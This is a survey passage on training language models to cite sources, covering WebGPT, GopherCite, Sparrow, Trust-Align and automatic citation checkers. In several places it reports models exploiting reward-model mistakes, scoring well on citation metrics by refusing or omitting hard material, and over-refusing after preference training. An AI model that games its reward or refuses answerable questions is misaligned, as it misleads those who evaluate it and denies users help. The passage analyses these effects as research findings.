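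In reinforcement learning, the model receives a score only after it has finished browsing and written its answer. A well-chosen quotation receives no score of its own, but the model becomes more likely to quote that kind of passage because answers that follow such quotations tend to score well. Learning from delayed feedback is slow, so Nakano and colleagues had the model write 15 extra answers from the same references after each attempt. This roughly halved the number of samples it needed.

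With the penalty for diverging from the imitation-trained model, the total reward for one attempt is

$$R = r-\beta\sum_t \ln\frac{\pi(a_t)}{\pi_0(a_t)}$$

where $\pi(a_t)$ is the probability that the current model gives to the token it wrote at step $t$, $\pi_0(a_t)$ is the probability that the imitation-trained model would have given to it, and $\beta$ is 0.02. If the current model writes a token with probability 0.9 where the old one would have given it 0.3, the cost is $0.02 \times \ln 3$, or about 0.02 points. One such change is cheap, but an answer full of phrases that the original model would almost never have written is expensive.

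The penalty was mild in practice. When Nakano and colleagues stopped training the largest model, the sum in the formula averaged about 12, which works out to a penalty of 0.24 points. An answer with a lead of 0.24 points should win only about 56% of comparisons. Stopping early, after 18 rounds of updates, provided much of the protection against exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The WebGPT models in the main tests used imitation and best-of-n reranking without reinforcement learning, which added little once reranking was in place.

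### Why references improve the feedback

Nakano and colleagues give two reasons why references improve human feedback. The first is accuracy, because judging whether a passage supports a claim is much easier than researching the claim. A rater who knows nothing about the history of swearing can still compare a sentence about it with an extract from a radio station's website.

The second reason is that the feedback is less noisy, because different raters agree more often. Raters who are asked whether a claim is true must each decide where to look and when to stop looking. It is easier to write unambiguous instructions for checking a claim against a fixed set of passages. Consistent ratings also save money, since the reward model needs fewer comparisons to learn the same thing.

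Even with references, two WebGPT raters agreed only 73% of the time, counting a tie against a definite preference as half an agreement. If each rater independently picked the "right" answer with probability $q$, two raters would agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. Agreement of 73% would then imply that $q$ is about 84%, so roughly one comparison in six would give the reward model a wrong label. In practice, disagreements probably cluster on close calls, where a wrong label does less harm.

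References plausibly help raters agree, but Nakano and colleagues don't report how often raters agreed without them, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Part of the gain also comes from asking raters whether the sources support an answer, which is easier to judge than whether the answer is true.

### Exact quotations in GopherCite

GopherCite, which DeepMind described in March 2022, is a version of Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. The software sends the user's question unchanged to Google Search and gives the model long excerpts from the resulting pages. The model's task is to find a passage in these excerpts that supports an answer, without browsing the web itself.

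Menick and colleagues had the model write its answer and evidence as one string of text with three parts: a claim, the title of a document, and a quotation from that document. Special punctuation shows where each part begins and ends. If the question is what kind of dog Scooby-Doo is, the claim is "A Great Dane dog", the title is "Scooby-Doo", and the quotation describes a cartoon series featuring "their talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo". Software can split this string and show the quotation in its own box.

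Even after imitation training on this format, GopherCite's quotations were perfect only about 75% of the time. Menick and colleagues used constrained sampling to prevent the remaining errors. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one. While GopherCite is writing a quotation, the software rules out every token that would produce a sequence that isn't in the documents. Suppose a page says that a ship arrived "on 15 September 1773", and the model has quoted as far as "September". It can continue with "1773" or end the quotation, but it can't write "1774". The same restriction applies to the title, but not to the claim.

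The researchers' software for this was only a prototype, so during reinforcement learning they also subtracted points for malformed answers, such as those with a wrong title or an empty quotation.

Constrained sampling guarantees that a quotation is exact, but not that it is relevant. The raters had to teach the model which passages support which claims.

The order of the three parts also matters. WebGPT saves its quotations and then writes from them, whereas GopherCite writes the claim first and then looks for a quotation to go with it. In terms of probability,

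$$P(\text{claim, evidence}) = P(\text{claim})\times P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{claim})$$

with every term also depending on the question and the retrieved pages. One advantage is that the model can find evidence for a claim supplied by someone else. But this order also leaves room for post-rationalization, even though the model has the pages in its input when it writes the claim.

### Learning from ratings alone

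GopherCite needed examples of the three-part format before it could learn from preferences. Menick and colleagues showed the original Gopher a few handwritten examples and had it generate tens of thousands of candidate answers, rather than paying people to write them. Raters picked out the good ones, and the model trained on about 5,000 of these. For questions that call for longer explanations, Gopher wrote only the claim in the first candidates, and a program chose the most similar text on the page as evidence.

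With this bootstrapping, people judge answers instead of writing them, which is usually quicker. It works only if the original model sometimes produces a good answer by itself, which Menick and colleagues note had only recently become realistic.

Raters saw a question and two answers, each with its quotation and the title of the page. They couldn't see the web address, and had instructions not to search for anything. For each answer, they decided whether it was "plausible", meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply in conversation, and whether it was "supported", meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. A good answer needs both:

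| Question | Answer | Quotation | Plausible | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the ancestors of the domestic goat originate? | Western Asia | Traces goats to a wild ibex in western Asia | yes | yes |
| Which town in West Yorkshire, on the River Aire, is home to a rugby league team? | Castleford | Says that Castleford has a rugby league team | yes | no |
| Why do strawberries have their seeds on the outside? | Because they are the only fruit that does | Says that they are the only fruit that does | no | yes |

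The Castleford answer is correct, but its quotation doesn't mention the county or the river. The strawberry answer matches its source but explains nothing. If raters judged only whether the quotation supports the answer, a model could score well by repeating any sentence on the right topic.

Raters then chose the answer they preferred, but if only one answer was both plausible and supported, they were instructed to choose it. Otherwise they could weigh other qualities, such as helpfulness, fluency and how little the reader had to read. This rule ties preferences to support more tightly than WebGPT's ranked list of criteria does.

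Menick and colleagues also screened their raters. In the first round, 100 people rated 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated, and only 24 reached the 85% agreement needed to qualify. The pool eventually grew to 113 people, who supplied all the human ratings used in training.

The reward model, which had 7 billion parameters, learned from 33,242 pairs of answers. People rated 27,425 of these. Menick and colleagues built the other 5,817 automatically from FEVER, the collection of short factual claims labelled by whether Wikipedia supports them. Some of these pairs contained a claim and its negation, with the same quotation attached to both. Others attached a genuine quotation to one copy of a claim and random sentences to the other, so the reward model could tell them apart only by the evidence. When the researchers rated 50 of the constructed pairs themselves, they agreed with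 the automatic label 87% of the time.

The reward model receives the quotation but not the page it came from, because the raters don't see the page either. It therefore can't learn to detect quotations that are misleading out of context. Besides predicting which answer raters prefer, the model predicts whether each answer is both plausible and supported. The two tasks count equally in its training.

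Menick and colleagues generated answers, rated them and retrained the model in four cycles with short factual questions, then two more with ELI5. The finished system writes up to 64 answers, each based on a single web page, and shows the one with the highest reward, so reranking determines the page as well as the wording. The best versions gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of the short questions and 67% of the ELI5 questions.

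### Declining to answer

The highest-scoring answer to a hard question may still be poor, so Menick and colleagues set a threshold on the reward score. If no answer reaches it, the system returns "I don't know." This needs no further training, and the developer can change the threshold at any time. For bad questions, WebGPT instead has a command for ending the search without an answer. Some of its human demonstrations also avoid answering, so the model itself determines whether to respond.

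When GopherCite attempted about 70% of the short questions, around 90% of its answers were plausible and supported. For ELI5, the figure rose from 67% to about 80%. These percentages imply roughly the following results per hundred questions:

| Questions | Policy | Good answers | Bad answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | answer everything | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Short | decline the lowest-scoring 30% | 63 | 7 | 30 |
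| ELI5 | answer everything | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| ELI5 | decline the lowest-scoring 30% | 56 | 14 | 30 |

On the short questions, the threshold removes about 13 of the 20 bad answers but also withholds 17 good ones. It does better on ELI5, where it removes 19 bad answers and withholds 11 good ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a bad answer is than no answer, so an adjustable threshold is useful. The test sets were small, with 115 short questions and 121 from ELI5, so each figure could easily be off by several points.

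With the threshold in place, GopherCite did better on the short questions than the dataset's human-written answers, 83.5% of which were plausible and supported. But the people who wrote those answers could not decline the hard questions.

Menick and colleagues also tried thresholds on the probability the model assigned to its own answer, but the reward score worked better. That makes sense, since an answer can be improbable just because there are many ways to word it, whereas the reward model was trained to predict what raters think of the answer.

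It is less obvious why one threshold should work for every question, because raters only compare answers to the same question. Those comparisons don't put the scores for different questions on a common scale. If the reward model added ten points to every answer about goats, its predictions for the comparisons would stay the same, but the system would never decline a question about goats. The second task may help, since it involves judging whether a single answer is good enough.

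The score predicts how a rater would judge the quotation, so this kind of abstention protects users from weak evidence much better than from convincing evidence for a false claim.

### Conversation and search in Sparrow

GopherCite answers one question at a time. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to conversation with Sparrow, a chatbot based on DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Conversation creates two new problems. First, a question may depend on earlier messages. A user who has been talking about the astronauts on the International Space Station might ask "What do they do up there?", which is useless as a search query on its own. Second, many messages, such as "How are you?", don't need a reply with a source.

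To solve the first problem, Sparrow writes its own queries. The conversation it reads has four kinds of turn: user, Sparrow, search query and search result. Sparrow writes each query with the earlier conversation in view, so it can work out who "they" are. The software then adds a search result, a fragment of up to 500 characters from one web page, and Sparrow writes its reply.

Beside each reply, the user sees the same web page fragment that Sparrow used to write it. The software copies this fragment directly from the page, so the model can't misquote the evidence shown. The fragment is also the only new outside text Sparrow had for that reply, whereas GopherCite reads thousands of words and shows a sentence or two. A single fragment can support only a limited amount of information, while WebGPT can combine several quotations from different pages. Glaese and colleagues used short fragments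 because the model's limited input also had to hold the whole conversation. They note that Sparrow often copies its evidence word for word.

To solve the second problem, Glaese and colleagues changed what raters compare. In the main version of the task, raters saw a conversation and four possible replies, two written with a search and two without, and picked the one they thought best. Their choice reflected the wording of the reply, the quality of the search query, and whether showing a source was a good idea at all. For example, if the user had asked how Sparrow was feeling, raters would tend not to pick a reply with a web page attached.

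Glaese and colleagues collected 32,405 of these four-way comparisons and about 17,500 with other numbers of replies. They also reused 23,412 comparisons from GopherCite. They split each comparison into pairs of the winner and one loser, and added a reply from an unrelated conversation to each pair. The reward model then learned to predict the winner of the three, using

$$P(\text{reply } b \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{r_b}}{\sum_i e^{r_i}}$$

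With only two replies, this formula is the same as WebGPT's. Including the unrelated reply trains the reward model to penalize off-topic replies. If a reply used a search, the researchers also made shortened copies of the comparison that stopped at the query or the search result. The reward model could then score a query before Sparrow had written anything based on it.

Sparrow's reward model, like GopherCite's, also had to predict whether sourced replies were plausible and supported. Glaese and colleagues found that this made it better at predicting preferences, whereas Nakano and colleagues had seen no significant gain from similar extra tasks. Sparrow's raters could also mark every reply as bad. Training then treated an imaginary reply with a score of zero as the winner, which pushed the bad replies' scores down. This helps put scores from different conversations on a common scale, which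 comparisons alone don't do.

Sparrow then went through reinforcement learning, in which it wrote both sides of the conversation and the search queries. The reward model scored each query as soon as Sparrow wrote it, so the score did not depend on whether the query led to a good reply. Whether to search was decided at random during this stage, so reinforcement learning taught Sparrow how to reply with and without a source, but not when to use one.

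### Choosing when to show a source

That choice comes from reranking. For each turn, Sparrow writes four replies without searching. It also writes two search queries, takes two results for each, and writes one reply for each result. The system scores all eight replies and shows the best one, along with its source if it has one. The score is

$$R=\frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+e^{\bar r}}\times\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

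The first factor is the probability that raters would prefer this reply to one with the average score $\bar r$. The second is the geometric mean of the probabilities $p_i$ that Sparrow has followed each of its rules, such as not pretending to be human and not giving medical advice. A separate model estimates these probabilities.

Suppose the average score is 0 and no reply breaks a rule. If the user asks for the radius of the Earth, a sourced reply might score 1 and an unsourced one 0. The first factor is then 0.73 for the sourced reply and 0.50 for the unsourced one, so the user sees the sourced reply. If the user asks "How are you?", the sourced reply might score −1, which makes its first factor 0.27, so the user sees the unsourced reply. The system makes both choices without a component that classifies questions as factual.

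The rules have limited influence on the total score. If all 23 of Sparrow's rules enter the formula, a reply that almost certainly breaks one ($p_i=0.01$) but perfectly follows the others still has a second factor of 0.82. With a preference score of 1, its total would be 0.60, higher than that of an average reply that breaks no rules. This may partly explain why Sparrow was no better than an untrained baseline at avoiding medical advice. Glaese and colleagues themselves point to a shortage of training data on some rules, raters who didn't know the rules, and Sparrow's ability to find convincing web pages that support such advice.

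When Sparrow gave evidence on turns that called for a factual reply, raters judged the reply plausible and supported 78% of the time. That figure excludes turns where Sparrow should have shown a source but didn't. Sparrow showed a source on 84% of the turns where raters thought one was necessary, so about 66% of those turns got a plausible reply with adequate support. The 78% resembles citation precision and the 66% resembles citation recall, though each reply counts as a single claim in both.

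These percentages also depend on who does the rating. Menick and colleagues measured GopherCite's best version at 67% on their ELI5 test. When Glaese and colleagues reran the test, GopherCite scored 59% and a version of Sparrow that always searched scored 54%. The margins of error are about seven points, so the two systems were roughly equal, and a gap of a few points between figures from different papers means little. Sparrow's raters also often disagreed with one another. Two raters choosing the best of three replies agreed 67% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance.

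Sparrow's choices about when to show a source matched raters' judgments around 90% of the time across 631 turns, including answers to 100 conversational questions added to test this ability. Judging from the other figures, a little over 40% of the turns needed a source, so a system that never showed one would have matched raters less than 60% of the time. Raters judged whether a source was needed before they saw the replies, but Glaese and colleagues trained Sparrow only on the raters' choices between replies, so it had no direct training on when sources are needed.

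Sparrow's most common mistake was leaving out a source that raters had asked for, which happened on 7% of turns. In about half of these cases, the raters agreed after reading the reply that a source wouldn't have been useful. Some of the others were medical questions that Sparrow had rightly declined to answer, and some were labelling errors. In the rest, every search result was poor and a reply without a source scored higher, so the user got an unsourced answer.

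## Does preference training work better than imitation?

Nobody has compared LaMDA, the main system trained to imitate people's corrections, with a preference-trained system such as GopherCite on equal terms. LaMDA's groundedness reached 73% and GopherCite's best score was 80%, but GopherCite had twice as many parameters and answered standalone questions instead of continuing conversations. LaMDA's raters could also search the web to confirm a claim, while GopherCite's had to judge it from one quotation. The usable evidence comes from individual projects that trained one base model in several ways and scored the results the same way.

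### Choosing among WebGPT's answers

Nakano and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on the largest WebGPT model, which had 175 billion parameters. The preference formula converts the share of comparisons that a system wins, $P$, into a difference in score, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$:

| Comparison | Share won | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 reranking against imitation alone | 68% | 0.75 |
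| Reinforcement learning against imitation alone | 58% | 0.32 |
| Best-of-64 reranking against the human demonstrators | 56% | 0.24 |

Reranking gained more than twice as much as reinforcement learning. If the differences can be added together, as the formula assumes, imitation alone scored about 0.51 points below the demonstrators and would win only about 37% of comparisons with them. Nakano and colleagues conclude that human feedback was essential because a model that only copies people shouldn't beat them more than half the time, though they allow that it might by making fewer random mistakes.

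More demonstrations would also have helped, but slowly. Doubling their number raised the imitation-trained model's score on a separate reward model by about 0.13 points. At that rate, matching the gain from reranking would take nearly six doublings, or about 340,000 demonstrations and 85,000 hours of work. The 16,000 comparisons used to train the reward model for reranking took about 2,700 hours. The trend might not hold that far, but the gap is so large that a rough estimate is enough to compare the two.

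The size of the advantage also depends on how carefully researchers train the imitation baseline. Nakano and colleagues closed much of the gap they had first seen between imitation and reinforcement learning just by tuning the imitation model's training length and the randomness of its output.

### GopherCite's four versions

Menick and colleagues measured how often raters found an answer both plausible and supported. The margins are 90% confidence intervals:

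| Version | Short questions (115) | ELI5 questions (121) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, one answer | 50.4% ± 7.7 | 36.4% ± 7.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% ± 7.5 | 46.3% ± 7.5 |
| Imitation, best of 64 | 80.0% ± 6.1 | 57.9% ± 7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (short) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8% ± 6.7 | 66.9% ± 7.0 |

With so few questions, two versions have to differ by about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Reranking added 30 points to the imitation-trained model's score on short questions and 22 on ELI5, both well above that threshold. Reinforcement learning without reranking added 10.5 and 9.9 points. Each gain is just below the threshold, but together they are fairly good evidence of a real improvement.

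When answers are reranked, it is unclear from the data whether reinforcement learning helps. The reinforcement-trained model scored 5 points lower than the imitation-trained model on short questions and 9 points higher on ELI5, but neither difference is larger than the uncertainty. Menick and colleagues also chose best-of-16 for ELI5 because it had done best there, which slightly favours that version. When raters compared best-of-64 answers with top-rated Reddit answers, they preferred the reinforcement-trained model's answers 42.9% of the time and the imitation-trained model's 41.7% of the time.

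"Imitation" also means something different in GopherCite than in WebGPT. GopherCite trained its baseline to imitate answers that the original Gopher had written and raters had approved, so the baseline already reflected some human judgement. Even so, a single answer from the baseline was no better on ELI5 than one from a simpler method without fine-tuning, which prompted Gopher for an answer, attached the most similar text from the web page, and scored 42.1%.

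### Sparrow's evidence table

Glaese and colleagues compared seven versions of Sparrow on turns where raters wanted a factual reply. The supervised version was trained to imitate replies that raters preferred. The baseline was Chinchilla with a handwritten prompt and no fine-tuning. "Good evidence" means raters judged the reply plausible and supported. The last column is the product of the two before it, which is the share of all these turns that received a reply with good evidence.

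| Version | Evidence good, when shown | Evidence shown | Good evidence, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, model decides whether to search | 57% ± 5 | 84% | 48% |
| Prompt only, model decides | 70% ± 6 | 70% | 49% |
| Prompt only, always searches | 61% ± 2 | 100% | 61% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 2 | 68% ± 4 | 87% | 59% |
| Prompt only, best of 8 | 71% ± 4 | 88% | 62% |
| Imitation, best of 8 | 76% ± 4 | 91% | 69% |
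| Reinforcement learning, best of 8 | 78% ± 5 | 84% | 66% |

The margins here are 90% intervals recalculated from the number of turns. Glaese and colleagues also label their margins for this table as 90% intervals, but those are only one standard error wide.

Imitation taught the model to show evidence more often than the prompted model did, but didn't increase the number of replies with good evidence. Over all the turns that needed a source, the two versions are level at 48% and 49%. Counting only the turns on which each version showed a source, the figure is 57% after imitation and 70% for the prompted model. The prompted model showed a source less often, and may have scored higher on this measure by skipping the turns where good evidence was hard to find.

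Reranking again made the biggest difference. With eight candidates, the imitation-trained and reinforcement-trained versions score too closely to separate, and each leads in some columns of the table. The table can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning on a single reply, because even the best-of-2 version used the reward model to choose between a reply with a source and one without.

### Why choosing beats copying

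Imitation training makes every token of an example more likely, without giving extra weight to the words that decide whether a claim is supported. It also never shows the model a bad answer labelled as bad. As a result, the model's answers vary in quality. Reranking makes use of this variation because it needs only one good answer among many and a way to recognize it.

If each answer is good with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ answers is good is

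$$1-(1-p)^n$$

On GopherCite's short questions, the chance $p$ that a single answer was good was about 0.5. If $p$ were the same for every question, four answers would include a good one 94% of the time. But even with 64 answers to choose from, the system showed a good one only 80% of the time. Part of the shortfall must come from hard questions, for which the model almost never writes a good answer. The rest comes from the reward model picking a bad answer when a good one was available.

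Extra attempts are more valuable when a model has to search, because it can't predict which pages will be useful. With 64 attempts, WebGPT could visit many more websites and then evaluate what it had found. GopherCite's candidates also drew on different pages.

Reinforcement learning adds little to reranking, partly because both use the same reward model. It also makes the model's answers more alike, so there is less variety to choose from when reranking. Menick and colleagues suggest that this reduced variety may help explain their result on short questions, as may their use of more ELI5 questions in reinforcement learning.

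Reinforcement learning is also more likely to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Picking the best of $n$ answers can move a system away from the original model by at most

$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

on the measure of divergence that WebGPT's training penalized. For 64 answers this is about 3.2, while reinforcement learning had moved WebGPT by about 12 when training stopped. Nakano and colleagues had trained the reward model mainly on answers from imitation-trained models, with and without reranking. It was therefore probably less reliable for the more unusual answers that reinforcement learning produced. GopherCite showed a possible symptom of this on ELI5, where the reinforcement-trained model's chosen answers became less plausible as the number of candidates grew.

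### What each method costs

Reranking and reinforcement learning need the same human labels, in addition to the examples used for imitation. All of these projects used at least some imitation, because the model needs some ability to write sourced answers before people can compare them.

Best-of-64 and reinforcement learning differ in when they use computing power. Best-of-64 generates 64 answers each time someone asks a question. Reinforcement learning requires a lot of computation during training, but each answer then takes no more than before. WebGPT's training took several hours for each round of updates, and Sparrow's kept five models in memory at once, which was practical only because they shared most of their parameters. For a service with many users, a gain of 10 points with no extra computation per answer could easily be worth more than a gain of 20 or 30 points with many times the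 computation.

A developer can also use the computing power for each answer to run a larger model instead of generating and reranking more answers. Nakano and colleagues found that a moderate amount of reranking was usually worthwhile. The efficient number of answers to generate was 4 for their smallest model, 16 for the middle one and 64 for the largest.

### Preference pairs without human raters

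Later researchers have mostly used smaller open models and cheaper data. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) introduced Trust-Align. The model receives a question and five passages. It should answer from the passages with citations, or refuse if they don't contain the answer.

Trust-Align uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, training minimizes

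$$L=-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},\qquad d=\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ gives the current model's probabilities, $\pi_0$ gives those of the model before this training, and $\beta$ is a constant. This is the same preference formula as before, but an answer's score is now how much more likely the model has become to write it. The model learns by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

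Song and colleagues built the preference pairs without asking people to choose between answers. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers by joining known correct claims to the passages that support them. If the passages were insufficient to answer the question, the preferred answer was a standard refusal. The rejected answers were mistakes by a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, such as citing irrelevant passages or answering when it should have refused. That model made mistakes on about 40,000 of 70,000 prompts, and Song and colleagues kept about 19,000 of the worst.

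DPO had a higher citation F1 than imitation alone in 25 of 27 comparisons, and the average gain was 4.8 points. The comparisons covered nine models, each tested on three sets of questions. An automatic support checker scored the citations.

The citation score covers only the questions a model answers, so a model can raise it by refusing the hard ones. Before this training, one Llama model answered only 1.5% of the questions in one set and scored 86.5% on citations. DPO made models answer fewer questions in 18 of the 27 comparisons. But refusals don't explain the whole gain, because citation F1 also rose in all nine comparisons where models answered more questions, by an average of 4.6 points.

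### Adding reinforcement learning on the same models

*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) reused the Trust-Align data and added reinforcement learning, with automatic rewards for correct answers, citations that supported them, and proper refusals. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

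The figures below are averages over four models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. The questions in ASQA are factual, those in QAMPARI call for a list, and those in ELI5 call for an explanation.

| Training | ASQA citation F1 | ASQA answered | QAMPARI citation F1 | QAMPARI answered | ELI5 citation F1 | ELI5 answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 81% | 72% | 47% | 33% | 42% | 24% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 84% | 54% | 52% | 31% | 54% | 14% |
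| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 86% | 59% | 41% | 49% | 54% | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 80% | 93% | 28% | 88% | 49% | 83% |

The passages had enough information to answer 64% of the ASQA questions, 30% of the QAMPARI ones and 21% of the ELI5 ones. DPO again improved citations but made the models refuse too often on ASQA and ELI5. It beat imitation in only 6 of 12 comparisons on an overall score that also counts correctness and refusals, compared with 26 of 27 in Song and colleagues' experiments. DPO's advantage over imitation has been more consistent for citations than for answers as a whole.

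Adding reinforcement learning after imitation raised the overall score on ELI5 by about 4 points but lowered it on QAMPARI by about 10. Sim and colleagues suggest that the strict reward led models to answer cautiously, listing only one or two items when the passages contained more. Their test also marks items wrong for small differences in wording.

Reinforcement learning alone did worse than imitation in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the comparisons were uneven because it used about 3,000 examples and imitation used about 10,000. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning scored about 15 points higher on average than the reverse order. A model has to produce some good answers before a reward can make them more common, and imitation teaches it to produce them.

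*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) isolates the effect of the training method more cleanly, though on a counting task instead of citation. One version of a 4-billion-parameter model learned by copying its own answers that had passed an automatic check, much as GopherCite copied Gopher's approved answers. The other learned by reinforcement from the same check and prompts, and scored 8 to 11 points higher. Repeating the copying for three rounds closed only about 30% of the largest gap. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model more than imitation does with the same feedback, at least on one artificial task.

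The choice of reward also matters. In *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), an agent that had learned to search by imitation cited fewer web pages after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. When the reward also took citations into account, the agent cited more pages than it had after imitation.

### Does imitation teach a model to make things up?

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of WebGPT's developers, has argued that imitation has a deeper flaw, which is that it can teach a model to answer questions when it doesn't know the answer. The Decoder reports the argument from his talk on reinforcement learning and truthfulness. Suppose a training example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". A model that already has this fact in its parameters learns to say what it knows. Now suppose another example asks for the name of the spin-off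 film about Han Solo. If the model has never encountered *Solo*, it can't learn from one example how to know such things, so it learns to produce a film title whether or not it knows the right one.

The problem also occurs in reverse. If the demonstrator admits ignorance of a fact the model has already learned, the model learns not to state that fact. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that imitation makes a model overconfident if its demonstrator has more knowledge than the model, and underconfident if the demonstrator has less. Better demonstrators can't solve this, because they can't see what is in the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning might, because it scores the model's own answers, and guesses will tend to score badly when the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

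The argument that imitation teaches models to invent facts is much weaker when the model and the demonstrator read the same sources. Training on an answer based on a passage in the model's input teaches the model to use the passage, whether or not the fact was already in its parameters. Nakano and colleagues designed WebGPT's browser so that demonstrators had essentially the same information as the model. But people remember pages they have read, while the model writes its answer from the saved quotations alone, so a demonstrator who used a remembered fact without quoting it would teach the model to invent facts.

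When demonstrators go beyond their sources, better examples can solve much of the problem without reinforcement learning. After Dziri and colleagues had people correct the replies in the Wizard of Wikipedia dataset, a model trained on the corrected replies gave unsupported replies less than half as often. The editors also removed opinions and personal stories, so demonstrators' knowledge from outside the sources wasn't the whole problem.

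Schulman also predicted that a small model will make up more if it copies a larger one. In Trust-Align's imitation stage, models with as few as half a billion parameters copied answers written by GPT-4. The smallest model had a citation F1 of 0.35% on ASQA with two examples in its prompt, and imitation raised this to 57.5%. Both GPT-4 and the small model had the passages, so the small model didn't need GPT-4's knowledge to support its claims.

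Models that answer from sources still need to learn when to refuse, but sources make this easier to teach. A person or program preparing the examples can check whether the passages answer the question, which is impossible for facts stored in a model's parameters. When Song and colleagues removed the unanswerable questions from their training data, two DPO-trained models answered every ASQA question, although the passages were insufficient for more than a third. With those examples restored, the models answered 65% and 56%. Preference training therefore didn't prevent overconfidence when the data contained no refusals. Even with refusals in the data, DPO's refusal score was only 0.6 points better than imitation's on average.

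Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably teach models when to refuse either. Llama 3.1 refused nearly every question before Sim and colleagues' reinforcement learning and answered every question after it. The training started with only answerable questions, so the model had probably stopped refusing before refusals were rewarded, which left no refusals to reinforce. Qwen 3, which has about as many parameters, answered 71% of the ASQA questions after the same training, fairly close to the ideal 64%.

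Schulman himself had doubts about learning from human preferences. A comparison shows which of two answers is better but not by how much, so it is a poor guide to when a model should express uncertainty. Raters also tend to approve of answers that sound right. His argument still applies to anything a model adds from its parameters, including the common knowledge that WebGPT's raters accepted without a source.

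## Can automatic checks of citations replace human judgement in training?

Human raters are too slow to score every answer that a model writes during reinforcement learning. WebGPT and GopherCite instead used reward models that predicted raters' preferences. Software can also check each citation, as Sim and colleagues did when they rewarded models for well-supported answers. This gives specific feedback with little human effort, but the model then learns to write whatever the software accepts.

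### How a support checker decides

A support checker takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. Researchers call this task natural language inference. They had built large collections of labelled examples for it before anyone trained chatbots to cite, and a language model fine-tuned on those examples becomes a function

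$$\phi(\text{premise},\text{hypothesis})=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the premise entails the hypothesis}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An automatic citation check treats the cited passage as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, then tests whether the premise entails the hypothesis. This approximates the AIS (Attributable to Identified Sources) test, under which a passage *P* supports a claim *s* if an ordinary hearer would accept "According to *P*, *s*".

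Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built the ALCE benchmark, which tests entailment with an 11-billion-parameter checker called TRUE. ALCE divides its sources into 100-word passages and treats each sentence of an answer as one claim. For citation recall, a sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages, joined together, entail it. For citation precision, a citation scores 1 if its sentence passed the recall test and the citation isn't irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't entail the sentence by itself and the other cited passages entail the sentence without it.

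Suppose a sentence cites passages 2, 4 and 5, which together entail it. If 4 and 5 each supply half of the information, both are relevant, because removing either one leaves the sentence without full support. Passage 2 is irrelevant if it adds nothing to them.

ALCE's rule against redundant citations can penalize reasonable ones. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a sentence that makes two claims, where one passage supports both and another supports only the second. ALCE marks the second passage as redundant, though a reader might find the confirmation useful.

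ALCE's automatic checker agreed with human annotators 85% of the time on citation recall and 78% on citation precision, and it ranked the tested systems in the same order as they did. That is good enough for comparing systems built without the checker, but training requires a more reliable one because it favours answers that the checker overrates.

Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic citation recall. On ASQA, recall rose by 8.6 points when measured by the automatic checker, but by only 4.6 points when measured by human annotators. On ELI5, the gains were 10.2 and 8.9 points respectively. The answers improved on both datasets, but on ASQA nearly half of the apparent gain came from choosing answers that the checker scored too highly, even with only four to choose from.

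### Separate rewards for facts, sentences and citations

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, turned ALCE's measures into a training signal. Their 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rarely cited anything at first, so they began by having it imitate answers from ChatGPT. They then scored its own answers with three rewards:

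- **Correctness:** 0.2 points for each key fact on the dataset's list that the answer includes, and −0.2 for each one it omits.
- **Recall:** 0.2 for each sentence that its cited passages entail, and −0.2 for every other sentence.
- **Precision:** 0.2 for each relevant citation, and −0.2 for each irrelevant one.

Suppose the question is when the United States broke away from England, and the list has two key facts: the declaration of independence in 1776 and the Treaty of Paris in 1783. The model writes one sentence about each. The first sentence cites a passage that supports it and another that is irrelevant, while the second has no citation.

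| Answer | Correctness | Recall | Precision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Irrelevant citation removed | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Irrelevant citation removed, good one added to the second sentence | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Second sentence deleted instead | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Deleting the uncited sentence lowers the total from 0.4 to 0.2, but only because of the correctness reward. If the reward counted only citations, deleting the sentence would raise the score from 0 to 0.2, and the model would learn to leave out facts it could not easily source.

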